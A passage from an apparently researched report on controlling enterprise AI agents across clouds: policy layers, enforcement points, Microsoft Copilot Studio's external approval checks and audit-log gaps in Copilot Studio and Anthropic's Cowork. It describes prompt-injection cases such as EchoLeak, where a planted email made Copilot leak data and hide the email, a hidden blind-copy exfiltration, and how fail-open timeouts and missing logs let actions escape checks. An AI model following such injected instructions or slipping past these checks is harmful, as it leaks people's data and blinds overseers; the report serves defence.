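There is little evidence that such translation works. Raghav and colleagues demonstrate it on a single request, "Read customer data in the sales database", which their system correctly turned into a read of that database by the right user. A language model did the translating, while ordinary software supplied the user's identity. Using a language model is hard to reconcile with their claim that identical events always produce identical requests. They acknowledge that they need a much larger test, and they don't show the same action arriving from two clouds. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) comes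 closer to the retailer's problem. It examines whether one policy gives the same decision at four places where a company might intercept a call, and lists translation among three possible causes of failure.

### Library, sidecar or gateway

The layer also needs a component near each agent that can pause a call until the policy decision arrives. The retailer could use a library inside the agent's process, a separate program beside each agent (a sidecar) or a gateway on the network.

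A library is the easiest to add, but compromised agent code can bypass it. Zou and colleagues point to Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine runs in the same process as the agent. An attacker who can run code in that process could skip the check or change its result. Even an intact library may check only the tool call and its parameters, and miss what happens if the tool starts another program. Zou and colleagues propose a rival design that also monitors programs' requests to the operating system. This monitoring requires control of the machine, which customers of a managed runtime usually don't have.

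A sidecar runs separately from the agent, so the agent's code can't easily change the sidecar's rules. The agent could still bypass it if the network offers another route, so *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining sidecars with network rules that force traffic through them. Sidecars also require a platform that lets the customer run a second program beside the agent.

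Compromised code can bypass a gateway in the same way, by taking another route. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a central gateway as simpler to run and audit, but warns that it may become a bottleneck. A gateway also can't enforce rules on an agent's memory reads or on what code does inside a sandbox.

| | Library | Sidecar | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can compromised agent code avoid it? | Yes, by skipping or altering the check | Only if another network route is open | Only if another network route is open |
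| Delay | Lowest, with no network trip | Low, with a short trip beside the agent | Highest, especially if it is in another cloud |
| Upkeep | A version for each framework; agents need redeploying after updates | One copy for each agent | One service, which has to stay available for all agents |

The rule check is fast. Tallam measured a few microseconds for the core of a policy engine. Raghav and colleagues measured a median of 3.1 milliseconds with 1,000 rules and 17.2 with 5,000. The time rises because their engine checks the rules one by one. None of these figures includes a trip between clouds. If that trip added 30 milliseconds to each of 20 tool calls, a task would take 0.6 seconds longer, which is little compared with the time a model takes to write 20 responses. Extra processing can add much more time. A plug-in that removes personal data took 2.4 seconds on average in the test by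 Raghav and colleagues, so running it on all 20 calls would add 48 seconds.

The retailer can combine these approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a mixed design in which sidecars enforce rules about a single agent and a central gateway handles rules that involve several agents. A sidecar could enforce the $500 limit, and the central gateway could enforce the rule about customer records and email.

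None of this covers calls that never reach a check, and Raghav and colleagues note that this is true even of their default denial. They recommend listing every route by which an agent can affect the outside world and marking each as checked, blocked or an accepted risk. For the retailer, that list would include any password an agent holds for Salesforce.

### VeriWeave Govern's 60,000 test cases

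*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) reports the largest test of these designs. Its policy layer allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person for review. The layer can also require evidence, such as an approved change ticket, before allowing an action. It sends actions it doesn't recognise to review.

VeriWeave Govern reached a mean accuracy of 0.9888 on 60,000 labelled cases. None of its roughly 670 errors was a false allow, where the system permits an action that was labelled to be stopped or reviewed.

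A program generated all of these cases, 2,000 in each of 30 runs, across five fields that included healthcare and financial services. Some contained attacks, such as forged signatures or outdated evidence. A fixed reference policy, which the researchers call an oracle, supplied the correct answers. As they acknowledge, this oracle contains the same ideas about evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces. The result shows that VeriWeave reliably applies its makers' rules, even against the attacks they anticipated, but not whether those rules suit a real company or how often a real attacker would succeed.

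The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, and these results are more informative for a designer than the headline score. VeriWeave wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases without the evidence check and 21.2% without the rule that a denial overrides a permission.

In a smaller test, two people separately labelled 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules and agreed on every one. VeriWeave matched their labels in 80% of cases. In the other 30, it sent actions they had allowed for human review. They had allowed 80 actions in total, so VeriWeave sent 37.5% of the acceptable ones for review. At that rate, a company with 1,000 acceptable actions a day would have 375 needless reviews, which would take 12.5 hours at two minutes each. Reviewers under that load might start approving everything without reading it.

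Gemma 4 31B, a language model that judged the same scenarios, agreed with the people in 97.3% of cases and also made no false allows. This challenges the view that only fixed rules are safe enough. But the people wanted to stop or review only 70 of the actions. Even if those 70 were typical, a system with no false allows among them could still have a true false-allow rate of about 4%, at 95% confidence. The fixed rules' low score may also be due more to the particular rules than to the method, since the policy engines Cedar and Open Policy Agent scored the same as VeriWeave when they used translated versions of the policy.

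VeriWeave's test evaluates one proposed action at a time, and its request format has no separate field for the agent's earlier steps, so the test doesn't establish whether path rules work.

### Use in production

No one has reported running any of these designs in production on more than one cloud. Kyvvu's product probably comes closest, because it connects to Microsoft's Copilot Studio and to LangChain and LangGraph, two agent frameworks that aren't tied to one cloud. But it was still in development in March 2026, and Kaptein and colleagues reported no customer results. Raghav and colleagues list engines that span several clouds as future work. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested a single copy of their service, which handled 40,040 requests without a failure. Tran and colleagues present a reference design, and Tallam tested the core of an engine without live agents.

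A company that wants such a layer now would have to test for itself how well the translation and the shared record work. It could first have the layer record its decisions without enforcing them, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend for any new policy.

### A single point of failure

The main objection to a central layer is that every agent depends on it. Suppose the layer and each cloud are available 99.9% of the time, which means about 8.8 hours of downtime a year for each. An agent that needs both would be down for about 17.5 hours. An outage at AWS stops only the agents at AWS, but an outage of the layer stops the agents in every cloud if the layer fails closed, or lets them all run without policy checks if it fails open.

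Kaptein and colleagues accept the objection and call for backup copies. Two copies that failed independently would be down at the same time for only about half a minute a year. But a badly written rule could take down both at once, because both would receive it.

Tran and colleagues avoid much of the problem by separating the writing of rules from the decisions. Their central service only distributes rules, and a sidecar beside each agent applies them. If the central service fails, the sidecars can keep applying the rules they have, but they won't receive new prohibitions. This works well for the $500 limit. It doesn't work for the rule about customer records and email, because the sidecar at AWS needs information about what the agent at Google has just read. Rules that depend on activity in more than one cloud have the greatest need for a central layer, and they stop working when it fails.

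*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lets a company choose between failing open and failing closed according to the level of risk. The retailer might let agents read records during an outage but stop all refunds and emails. If the layer had no record of those reads when it came back, it should treat any task active during the outage as having touched the most sensitive data. Otherwise, it would treat the agents' histories as clean and allow the emails.

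A central layer is also an attractive target. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an attacker who controlled the engine could approve forbidden actions, and that the engine's audit trail contains the data the engine is meant to protect. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did not test attacks on the layer itself.

The retailer can limit the damage by keeping the controls in each cloud and letting the central layer only refuse requests that those controls allow. An attacker who took over the layer could then stop every agent, but couldn't make AWS's gateway allow a $50,000 refund.

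## Outside checks on agents in Microsoft's copilots

A customer using an enterprise copilot has no code or gateway of its own between the model and the tools, so it can add a check only where the vendor allows one. The retailer's office staff use Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using their email, files and chats. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in it that left customers almost entirely dependent on Microsoft.

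### EchoLeak

The start-up Aim Security discovered the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025 and reported it privately. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later used that email to answer a question, it could follow the instructions and disclose internal data to the attacker. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past several protections, including Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack.

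Aim Security called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee still had to use Copilot, but a routine request to summarise recent emails could be enough. Aim Security wrote in *EchoLeak* that the attacker could obtain anything Copilot had loaded for the conversation, such as the chat history and fetched files. Cybersecurity Dive lists OneDrive documents, SharePoint content and Teams conversations among the data at risk.

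The employee would have noticed little. The attacker could tell Copilot not to mention the email, and Reddy and Gujral write that the leak would have looked like a broken link or image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a repair. He said the delay was partly because the flaw was new and Microsoft's teams first had to learn about it.

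Microsoft and Aim Security made the flaw public on 11 June, after the fix. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. An assessment by the US cyber agency CISA, included in the GCVE (2025) catalogue entry, also recorded no exploitation. Customers would have had little evidence with which to confirm this independently, because Copilot's answers could hide the email that had caused the leak.

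The same entry shows that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and NVD rated it 7.5, but neither rating required customers to act. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because Microsoft counted damage beyond Copilot.

Customers still depend on Microsoft to repair these flaws. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another flaw through which Copilot could disclose information, and again states that Microsoft has fully fixed it and users need take no action. Central repair has a clear advantage over the fixes for Google's ADK, which required each customer to install them and redeploy. But customers can't speed up a central repair, and they may not know to be careful until it is finished.

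### Keeping outside email away from Copilot

Customers could have reduced their exposure to EchoLeak in advance with two settings that Aim Security mentions. One uses labels to restrict what Copilot can use, and the other makes Copilot ignore external email. The labels belong to Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) system, which applies a company's rules about where sensitive information may go. If the retailer had labelled its salary files and barred Copilot from them, an injected instruction couldn't have made Copilot reveal their contents.

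Microsoft began previewing a dedicated DLP control for external email in June 2026, a year after it disclosed EchoLeak. According to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), the control is off by default. Microsoft has postponed its general release from January to June 2027.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) reports a test in which Copilot could no longer find a message from Google once the DLP rule was on, although the message was still in the inbox. The rule also applies to messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so employees may suddenly get different answers to the same question.

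This is a stronger defence than a filter because Copilot never reads the attacker's email, however well disguised. But Copilot also can't read useful email from suppliers and customers, so the retailer's buyers could no longer ask it what a supplier had promised. The control also treats email from a company's other Microsoft 365 organisations as external. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the control only to likely targets, such as executives. The control doesn't block instructions planted in a shared document or in email from a colleague's hijacked account.

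### What Copilot Studio sends to an outside service

Microsoft gives customers more control over agents that they build in Copilot Studio. In September 2025, it previewed an interface that lets an outside security service approve or block these agents' actions. The service can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or a program that the customer writes. It resembles the central policy layer that researchers have proposed, except that Microsoft supplies the point at which the agent stops and waits for a decision.

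Each time an agent is about to use a tool, Copilot Studio sends the service a description of the planned call. Microsoft illustrates this for developers with an agent that emails customers:

| Information sent | Content in Microsoft's example |
|---|---|
| The user's message and recent chat | The user wants an email sent to the customer, and names John Doe when the agent asks which one |
| The planner's stated reason for choosing the tool | The user wants to notify the customer |
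| Outputs of earlier tools | The customer's email address, from a lookup by name |
| The tool and its proposed inputs | "Send email", addressed to the customer, with a blind copy to an address at evil.com |
| Details of the conversation | Identifiers for the agent, the user, the conversation and the step in the plan |

The planner, which picks the agent's next step, outputs a reason that fits the email to John Doe but doesn't mention the blind copy. Nobody asked for that copy, the address doesn't appear in the chat or the lookup, and John Doe wouldn't see that anyone else had received the message. In Microsoft's example, the service blocks the call and replies that the blind-copy field contains a noncompliant address.

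Microsoft lets the service set the rule for this decision. The service could accept only addresses that appear in the user's messages or in earlier tool outputs. This would catch the attack in the example, but not one in which someone had planted the address in the customer's record, because the lookup would then return it. A rule that allows blind copies only to the retailer's own domain would stop both attacks.

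The main recipient needs a different rule because customers use many different email providers. The service could compare the address with the one in the retailer's customer database. The planner's reason is a useful clue, but the service shouldn't rely on it, because a model that has followed an injected instruction may still give an innocent explanation for the call.

Because the service receives earlier outputs as well as the proposed call, it can also apply path rules, such as the one on emailing suppliers after reading customer records. Copilot Studio sends only recent messages and outputs, so the service should keep its own record of a long conversation under the conversation's identifier.

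### Defender as the outside service

Microsoft (2026) gives three scenarios in which Defender acts as the service. In the first, a finance agent processes everything that arrives in an invoice mailbox. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's reference documents for sensitive information and email it back. Defender blocks the search before it starts. A check is useful here because an incoming email triggers the agent and no employee is watching.

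In the second scenario, an insider plants instructions in a shared document, and an agent follows them and reads a confidential file that the insider can't open. Defender intervenes only when the agent tries to email the file's contents to an outside address. In the third, an attacker questions a public support chatbot about its abilities. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls.

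Microsoft's scenarios are illustrations based on observed and emerging techniques, and Defender succeeds in all of them. Microsoft doesn't report how many attacks Defender misses or how many legitimate calls it blocks.

The scenarios also describe a broader check than the developer guide, which mentions only tools. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio checks with Defender before an agent uses a tool, runs a knowledge search or starts a topic, which is a conversation flow set up by the agent's maker. A company that connects a different service should test whether Copilot Studio also contacts that service before knowledge searches, because Defender stopped the invoice attack at that stage.

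### A choice between allowing and blocking

The service can only allow or block the whole call. In the blind-copy example, the best result would be to remove the extra address and send John Doe the message. Instead, the agent stops and tells the user that it has blocked the message.

This limit can surprise customers whose security product normally edits text. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, if a customer's rule calls for a change, such as masking part of the text, CrowdStrike's product reports the match and lets the original call through. If the retailer wrote a rule to mask card numbers in outgoing email, the agent would send the full numbers. To prevent this in Copilot Studio, the retailer would have to change the rule from masking to blocking.

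The interface also has no check after a tool runs, so the service receives a tool's output only if the agent then makes another tool call. If an agent looks up one customer's address and discloses it in a chat reply to another customer, the service could have blocked only the lookup, which is a normal operation.

EchoLeak took data out this way, through Copilot's answer rather than a separate sending tool. Even if the interface had covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, the service would have had to detect a problem when Copilot searched for the data. Fixed rules about email recipients wouldn't have helped.

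When Defender blocks a call, it also raises an alert for the security team. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, the alert appears in the Defender portal only if an administrator has connected Microsoft 365 to Defender. Without the connection, Defender still blocks the call, but the team may not learn that someone is attacking the agent.

### One second to answer

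The service has less than 1,000 milliseconds to reply. Microsoft says in both the developer guide and the preview announcement that if no answer arrives in time, the agent treats this as "allow" and runs the tool.

Administrators can now choose what happens when an outside check responds late or an error occurs. Microsoft's setup instructions describe a "Set error behavior" option, which lets the agent continue by default but can be set to block the request instead. However, a note further down the same instructions still says that the agent proceeds if it receives no decision within one second. CrowdStrike's guide, as it stood in November 2026, supports the newer description, stating that Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator has configured after one second.

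The check therefore fails open unless an administrator changes the setting. The older statements probably either describe the default or were written before the option existed. The retailer can find out how its own agents behave by connecting a test service that waits two seconds before replying, then seeing whether the tool runs under each setting.

The default matters more for agents that make many calls. Suppose the service answers 99% of checks in time and its failures are independent of one another. The chance that an agent gets through ten calls with every one checked is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, so the chance of at least one unchecked call is:

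```
1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096, or 9.6%
```

If the retailer's agents carried out 1,000 such tasks a day, about 96 would include an unchecked call. Switching to "block" would remove the unchecked calls but interrupt those 96 tasks. A more reliable service is the better remedy. If it answered 99.9% of checks in time, about ten tasks a day would be affected.

If an attack depends on one particular call, such as the email with the blind copy, the chance that this call goes unchecked is 1%, not 9.6%. As with content filters, repeated attempts improve the attacker's odds. After 69 independent attempts, the chance of at least one unchecked call passes 50%.

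Real failures also tend to cluster. If the service went down once a day for 14.4 minutes, it would still be available 99% of the time. About 1% of short tasks would run during the outage, and all ten calls in each of those tasks would go unchecked. Fewer tasks would be affected than under the independent model, but an attack during the outage would face no outside check at any step.

Copilot Studio logs every exchange with the service, so the retailer can measure how often its service is late. Administrators configure the check for each environment (a separate workspace for agents and data) or group of environments, so the retailer can use different settings for different agents. For example, it could put agents that send email or change records in an environment that fails closed.

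### Which agents the check covers

The interface is for custom agents built in Copilot Studio. It doesn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot itself, where EchoLeak occurred, or the retailer's customer-service agent at Google. An administrator has to set it up for each environment or group, so agents in an overlooked environment run without it.

In Copilot Studio, the check works only for agents that use generative orchestration, in which a model chooses tools during the conversation. Microsoft skips it for "classic" agents, which follow steps their makers set in advance. This is reasonable because an injected instruction has less influence over a fixed sequence, but a badly designed classic agent can still carry out a harmful step.

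Microsoft uses "classic" for both an older experience for building agents and a type of orchestration. According to Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience*, makers using the classic experience can choose either classic or generative orchestration. Some agents labeled "classic" should therefore get the outside check. Microsoft's *Agents overview* says the new experience runs on a different orchestration system, which the setup instructions for the check don't mention.

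The labels are therefore a poor guide, and a test is more reliable. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a compatible service, has created a harmless prompt that the service always blocks. According to its *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System*, a customer can enter this prompt in any agent and should see an error message. The retailer could try it on one agent of each type and repeat the test after Microsoft changes the platform.

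The release status is unclear too. Microsoft planned to make the interface generally available on 10 December 2025, according to a copy of its notice published by itelio. In February 2026, Microsoft's setup instructions still described it as a preview and warned against using previews in production.

Since 1 July 2026, Microsoft has required an Agent 365 licence for Defender's protection of Copilot Studio agents. But Microsoft says in the same notice that real-time protection through an older product, Defender for Cloud Apps, is unchanged for customers who keep using it. Customers without the new licence should ask Microsoft whether real-time protection still covers their agents, or test whether it still blocks threats.

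The change had a more worrying effect on customers who already used Agent 365, where Defender can also check agents' actions at a tooling gateway. Microsoft (2026) previewed the gateway checks in April. These customers' existing blocking rules stopped blocking on 1 July, and administrators had to define them again on a new policy page. A company that missed the notice could have believed for months that Defender was stopping harmful calls when it was only recording them or doing nothing.

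### Comparable checks on other platforms

At Google, the retailer can attach a similar checking program to its Agent Gateway. Google's sample settings also give the program one second to answer, but they block the call if no answer arrives, whereas Microsoft's default is to allow it. The call includes the tool and its inputs but not normally the conversation behind them, so it would be harder for a program at Google to detect that nobody had asked for a blind copy, though it could still enforce a rule on the address.

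Customers of other platforms need the same protection. Gruss told Goldman that flaws like EchoLeak could affect agents on platforms such as Salesforce's Agentforce. A customer that runs agents on Agentforce, on ServiceNow or with OpenAI should ask the vendor whether an outside service can block a tool call before it runs. If it can, the customer should also ask what data the service receives, which agents the check doesn't cover, and what happens if the service doesn't respond.

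A platform's support for a security product doesn't mean the product can block an agent's actions. Wiz's connection to Agentforce, for example, can show that an agent has too much access to customer records, but Wiz doesn't describe a way to block what the agent does with them. Akamai's planned product would need either a blocking interface on each platform or a position in the path of tool calls.

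### Sending conversations to another company

EchoLeak is a good argument for an independent check. Microsoft had protected Copilot at several points, but the attack got past each one. Gruss told Goldman that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. An attacker who made the same effort wouldn't automatically know the retailer's own rules or how another company's product makes decisions. Gruss's company sells such products, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw.

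An outside service would also let the retailer reuse its rules. The program that enforces the refund limit on Google's cloud could also check refunds by Copilot Studio agents, once the retailer had written code to translate Microsoft's format.

The service is only partly independent, though, because it depends on Microsoft to call it, send it accurate information and follow its decision. If the service uses a model to look for suspicious text, wording that got past Microsoft's filter may get past that model too. Fixed rules about what a tool may do avoid this weakness.

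In return, the retailer has to share a lot of data. With each check, Copilot Studio sends the security company the user's message, recent chat and earlier tool outputs, and Microsoft says customers can't customise what it sends. If an employee asks an agent about sick leave, the security company receives the question and perhaps the employee's record. Microsoft warns that providers may process or store this data outside the customer's region, which could break the retailer's promises to its German customers.

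A provider may not use most of the conversation data sent to it. CrowdStrike, for example, receives the whole conversation but analyses only the tool's name and inputs when deciding whether to block a call. Its product might recognise evil.com as a forbidden address, but it wouldn't compare the address with what the user had asked for. CrowdStrike logs the latest message, the chat history and the inputs, unless the customer chooses to log only metadata. These logs may help someone investigate an attack later.

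With Defender, there is no need to involve another company, since Microsoft already handles the conversation. But the outside check is much less independent, because Microsoft also runs the agent and its built-in filters.

The retailer would do best to write its own small service for the agents that can send email, change records or move money. The service can check a few rules about recipients, amounts and tools in well under a second, and discard the conversation after each check. If the retailer also wants a security company's analysis, the service could forward only the tool's name and inputs, provided the company accepts requests without the chat history and answers quickly enough.

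A firm without developers would have to choose between Defender and an outside provider. An outside provider is an easy choice for agents that handle only product information, because their conversations are not very sensitive. If the agents handle personnel or customer records, the contract should first specify where the provider stores the conversations, how long it keeps them and who can read them.

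## Gaps in the activity records of Copilot Studio and Claude

A company that can't block an agent's action needs at least a record of it. On a vendor's platform, that record contains only the events that the vendor chose to log and its logging system captured. Tests of Copilot Studio show that the logging system can miss events that Microsoft had promised to record.

### Missing records in Copilot Studio

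Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative changes that Copilot Studio records in the Microsoft 365 audit log. Microsoft collects these records for every customer by default. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) compares the list with what the log contained. Datadog sells security monitoring, including alerts for Copilot Studio, and its researchers noticed the gaps while studying a phishing method.

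The researchers created a new agent, changed its login settings and its conversation logging, shared it with other users and published it. After 30 minutes, the log held only two kinds of Copilot Studio record, one for the agent's creation and one for general calls to the platform. The researchers waited 24 hours in case other records were slow to arrive, but none did. Four kinds of change had left no record:

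- a change to the agent's login settings
- a change to App Insights, the feature that can log the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent
- publishing the agent

Suppose an attacker had taken over the account of an employee who could edit the retailer's personnel agent. The attacker could have removed the agent's login requirement, turned off conversation logging, published the new version and questioned the agent anonymously from outside. Copilot Studio's ordinary conversation record covers only logged-in users, so it would have missed these conversations too. The retailer's investigators could have found out who had signed in to Copilot Studio, but not what that person had changed.

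Datadog found the gap on 29 August 2025 and reported it on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks, rated its severity "Important" and restored all four records by 5 October. Datadog had also reported a fifth missing record, but Microsoft replied that the logging worked as intended and changed its documentation.

On 13 November, Datadog told Microsoft that two of the four records had gone missing again: changes to logins and changes to conversation logging. These would be the clearest signs of the attack on the personnel agent. Microsoft planned another fix for 15 January 2026, but on 16 January one of the records was appearing only some of the time. On 2 March, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog published its findings on 10 March, when both records were still unreliable.

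Datadog doesn't report how often it repeated each test, only that the records appeared "occasionally, or not at all". Chance is unlikely to explain why the two companies got different results. If a record appeared one time in five everywhere, the probability of Microsoft seeing it in five tests out of five would be about 1 in 3,000. The fault more likely depends on the customer's setup or on some detail of the test, so the retailer can't tell from either company's result whether its own log has the gap.

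The retailer can find out by making the same changes to a harmless agent, but one test isn't enough for an intermittent fault. If the log drops a record 20% of the time, one test has only a 20% chance of catching the problem, while ten tests have about an 89% chance. Microsoft's list also uses a shorter name for the conversation logging record than the researchers did, so the retailer should search for both names.

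A safer method relies on the two records that stayed fixed. The retailer could raise an alert whenever someone publishes or shares an agent, then check the agent's login and logging settings directly.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a related fault in 2025. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, reports that the writer Zack Korman disclosed in August that users could get Copilot to use a SharePoint file without the audit record naming it. A dishonest employee could have worded a prompt to keep a file's name out of the log. The site tested Microsoft's fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or citing it, and the audit record named the file.

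### Cowork's late arrival in Anthropic's records

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a wider gap but told its customers about it. Its agent Cowork carries out office tasks using files in folders that an employee connects to it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork's activity was missing from audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API, which customers' software uses to retrieve records. Cowork stored its conversations on employees' computers, where administrators couldn't collect them centrally. Anthropic advised companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

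Anthropic narrowed the gap in August, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. On 3 August, the Compliance API began to return transcripts of Cowork sessions run in Anthropic's cloud, in beta. On 11 August, it added Cowork sessions on employees' computers and sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. Both additions left beta on 26 August. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, the beta excluded Claude Code on the web and any session that ran on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

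Those exclusions remained after the beta ended. The table shows coverage for Enterprise customers in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* and *Compliance API FAQ*.

| How the company uses Claude | Transcript in the Compliance API? |
|---|---|
| Cowork on an employee's computer | Yes |
| Cowork in Anthropic's cloud | Yes |
| Claude Code on an employee's computer, with a company account | Yes |
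| Claude Code in the cloud | No |
| Claude Code with a developer's API key | No |
| Claude Code through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry | No |
| The company's own agent, calling Claude with an API key | No, only administrative events |

Companies can also run the Claude desktop app, including Cowork, with a model from another cloud provider. *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from the AI security vendor Harmonic Security, says this mode has no Compliance API.

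Anthropic assembles transcripts of desktop sessions from requests that reach its own service, so it can't produce them for sessions that run through Bedrock or Google Cloud, where it never receives the conversation. That doesn't explain why Foundry is also excluded, since Anthropic operates the Claude models there. Foundry customers have grounds to ask for the same transcripts.

If the retailer's office staff use Cowork with company accounts and its developers use Claude Code through Bedrock, a search of the Compliance API for a leaked customer file covers only the office staff. To check the developers' use, the retailer would also have to search Bedrock's logs, provided it had turned them on before the leak.

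While the Compliance API is off, Anthropic doesn't record administrative events or capture sessions on employees' computers, and nobody can recover this data later. Anthropic's training lesson *Visibility* therefore recommends turning the API on before employees get access. An administrator can turn it off in Anthropic's developer console, but that change leaves a record, unlike the change to conversation logging that Copilot Studio didn't record.

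### What each kind of record can prove

Anthropic's customers can now use an audit log, session transcripts and telemetry, which is a stream of events that software sends while it runs.

The audit log can show that an employee created a chat at 14:05, but not that the agent then read a customer's address. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, an export of Claude's audit log covers the past 180 days and identifies chats only by number, without titles or content. Harmonic Security reported that the export still contained no Cowork events as of mid-September. Microsoft's audit log holds only an identifier for each conversation with a Copilot Studio agent. The text is stored in another system, and a separate tool attempts to retrieve it.

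The Compliance API's Activity Feed is a longer version of the audit log that keeps events for six years. On 24 September, Anthropic removed file names and document titles from the feed, including from events it had already recorded. Customers can still look up these names and titles with a more powerful key. The change probably protects confidential titles, but it also shows that a vendor can change what appears in old records, so customers who may need the feed as evidence should keep their own copies.

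A session transcript contains the employee's prompts, the agent's replies, its tool calls and the text those tools returned. It could show that Cowork read an order note with a planted instruction and then asked a tool to send an email. But it doesn't prove what happened on the employee's computer. If Claude runs a script that deletes a file without printing anything, the transcript contains the script but doesn't show whether it worked. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a beta feature that helps by letting a company run its usual monitoring software inside Cowork's virtual machine.

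Anthropic also leaves the model's reasoning, its standing instructions, the definitions of its tools, images and PDFs out of the transcripts. If an attacker hid an instruction in a PDF invoice, investigators would need to find the original file. The interface cuts long tool inputs and results at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more, up to about one megabyte each. The default limit could cut off an instruction near the end of a long document.

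Telemetry is better for timing and approvals. Cowork can send it in OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to a collector program that the customer runs. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the events include each tool call, how long it took, whether it succeeded, and whether the employee approved it or Claude went ahead under an existing permission. A shared identifier links everything that followed from one prompt. In current versions, the events leave out the text of prompts, replies and tool inputs unless the customer turns it on.

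| | Audit log | Session transcript | OpenTelemetry events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can help prove | Who signed in, created a chat or changed a setting | What the agent read, answered and asked its tools to do | Which tools ran, when, and whether a person approved |
| Can't prove alone | What the agent read or wrote | What happened on the machine | What the text said, under the default settings |
| Holder | Anthropic | Anthropic | The customer |
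| Kept for | Six years in the Activity Feed | Six years by default for sessions on employees' computers; no set period for cloud sessions | As long as the customer chooses |

The three are most useful together. If salary figures turned up in an outgoing email, the transcript could show which file Cowork read and what prompted it, and the telemetry could show whether the employee approved the email. The telemetry and the Compliance API share user identifiers, so the retailer can match their records.

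An auditor who finds no record of an agent's activity has to establish why before concluding that the agent did nothing. When someone requests a transcript that Anthropic can't supply, the same error may mean that the session never existed, that it belongs to another organisation, that its records have expired, or that Anthropic had agreed not to retain its data. Within a transcript, the label "not captured" can also cover text that Anthropic has stored but withholds under its own policies.

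### What a common format leaves open

OpenTelemetry makes it easier to collect events from different agents in one place. In October 2026, Anthropic began a beta that exports events in this format from agents that companies build on its own API. As with a shared policy layer, the retailer would still have to translate fields that vendors use differently. The vendor and the customer would also have to handle four other matters that the format does not cover.

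The format specifies how to write an event, but each vendor determines which events its software sends. Cowork sessions in the cloud can reach the customer's collector only if it is open to the public internet and its address meets several conditions. Otherwise, the cloud sessions send nothing, though Anthropic still lets the administrator save the settings and sessions on employees' computers can still report normally. A security team watching a busy dashboard could easily overlook the missing events, so it should run one test session in the cloud and one on an employee's computer, then check that both appear.

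Even when the setting that adds text to events is on, sessions that employees start on the web or in the mobile app never include the text. Microsoft also warns that Copilot Studio's logging doesn't cover some of the channels through which people use agents, and that one action can produce several records, so the number of records can exceed the number of actions.

Customers can create gaps themselves when they copy records. New transcripts take a few minutes to appear in the Compliance API. If the retailer's software checks every hour for activity since the last check, it can miss a session whose transcript had not yet appeared, and no later check will find it. Anthropic recommends that each check overlap the previous one by a few minutes.

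The retailer decides how long to keep the events it collects, but how long transcripts last depends on several settings. Anthropic lets companies shorten the period to as little as 30 days, and lengthening it later doesn't restore expired transcripts. Transcripts from Claude Tag, which works inside the messaging service Slack, disappear when someone deletes the Slack channel, so an employee allowed to delete the channel can delete the record of what the agent did there.

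**Identity.** On Anthropic's own service, each Cowork event includes the employee's email address. If the model runs on another cloud, Anthropic omits the address and uses a different field, whose content depends on a setting. A report that groups events by email would leave those employees out. For a scheduled Cowork task in the cloud, the Compliance API lists the agent as the session's owner and the person who started it in another field, so an investigator can distinguish the two and see that the task ran unattended.

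Cowork's telemetry includes the cost of each model request, but Anthropic calls these figures approximate and refers customers to their bills. Storing the records also costs money. If 1,000 employees each run 20 tasks a day with ten tool calls per task, they make 200,000 calls a day. Archiving those calls would take up to 4 gigabytes a day at the default limit of 10,000 bytes each for the input and the result, and up to about 420 gigabytes at the maximum of about one megabyte each. Most calls are far shorter, but a company that wants complete records has to plan for the long ones.

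### The State of Cloud Security survey

Many companies don't have records that separate people from agents. Pogorelec reported that 40% of organisations could not retrace their agents' actions. That figure comes from a Palo Alto Networks survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries, which Riley (2026) describes in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*. Among financial firms, the share was 46%.

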